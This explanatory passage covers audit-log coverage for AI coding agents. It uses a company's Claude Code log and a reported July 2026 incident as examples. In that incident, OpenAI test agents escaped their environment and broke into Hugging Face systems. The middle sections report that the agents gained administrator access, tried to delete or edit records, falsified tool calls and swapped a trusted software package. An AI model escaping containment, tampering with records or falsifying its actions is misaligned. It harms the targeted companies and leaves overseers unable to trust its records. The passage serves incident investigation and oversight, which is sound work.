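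> This log starts on 1 September 2026 and covers shell commands, file reads, file edits and external tool calls that Claude Code makes on company Macs and Linux computers, including calls by subagents and calls that Claude Code refuses. It does not cover commands that a person types, programs that a logged command starts, scheduled jobs or changes on remote services, so a person or a script may have run a command that has no entry. Each entry gives the time, account, computer, command or file path, permission decision and, if the call ran, its outcome, but not which settings a command changed. On 2 October, the security team ran ten test actions of each of six kinds, and the log had entries for all 60. The miss rate could still be up to 5 per cent overall, or 26 per cent for any one kind. From 14 to 16 September, the collector rejected all events from Linux computers, so the log has no Linux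 entries for those days. The company keeps the unsigned entries for 400 days in a database that two administrators can edit.

The company should date the statement and keep old versions. Someone who investigates a September incident the following March needs to know what the log covered in September.

### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published an account of its own investigation, and METR, an outside research organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident was far larger than a failed deployment on a developer's machine, but the investigators faced the same questions about missing records.

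METR worked mainly from two sources supplied by OpenAI: a copy of 1.2 million entries from a storage area that the agents had used as a message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself.

To measure how complete the transcripts were, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. This resembles a test with known actions, except that the agents had already supplied the actions. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. METR estimates that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Most of the transcripts were missing some of their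 agent's activity, so the set contained a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

Even if METR had traced all 100 messages, the true share could have been as low as 97 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 60 test actions. The estimate also applies only to this message board. Agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, though METR's searches of the transcripts suggest that this was a small part of their communication.

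The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls. The order of events close together remains uncertain. In one case, several agents seemed to have made a discovery before the agent that announced it, and METR says inaccurate times may explain this.

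METR also couldn't rule out changes to the records. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR found attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones, and considers significant changes unlikely. It estimates that over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, in what seemed to be small tests. It found no transcripts that agents had edited afterwards, but says they could have done so without METR noticing.

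OpenAI had a wider range of records: the agents' transcripts, alerts from its monitoring tools, preserved storage from the compromised service and files from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had investigated independently. It had already replaced two of the access credentials that OpenAI found among those files, and its own findings included the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Because these matches come from separately kept records, they are strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

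OpenAI's claims that something did not happen are harder to assess. For example, agents had replaced a trusted software package in the company's storage with their own version, and OpenAI "found no evidence" that any other task had downloaded or run it. The strength of that statement depends on whether OpenAI had a record of every download and program start in the affected period. OpenAI also describes several events as the "first confirmed" of their kind. In each case, the activity began no later than that event, but it may have started earlier without leaving a record that investigators found.

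Since the incident, OpenAI has begun adding sensors to individual machines and setting a common minimum for monitoring across its research systems. If these changes work as planned, OpenAI will be able to rule out more in a future incident, but they can't add entries for July.
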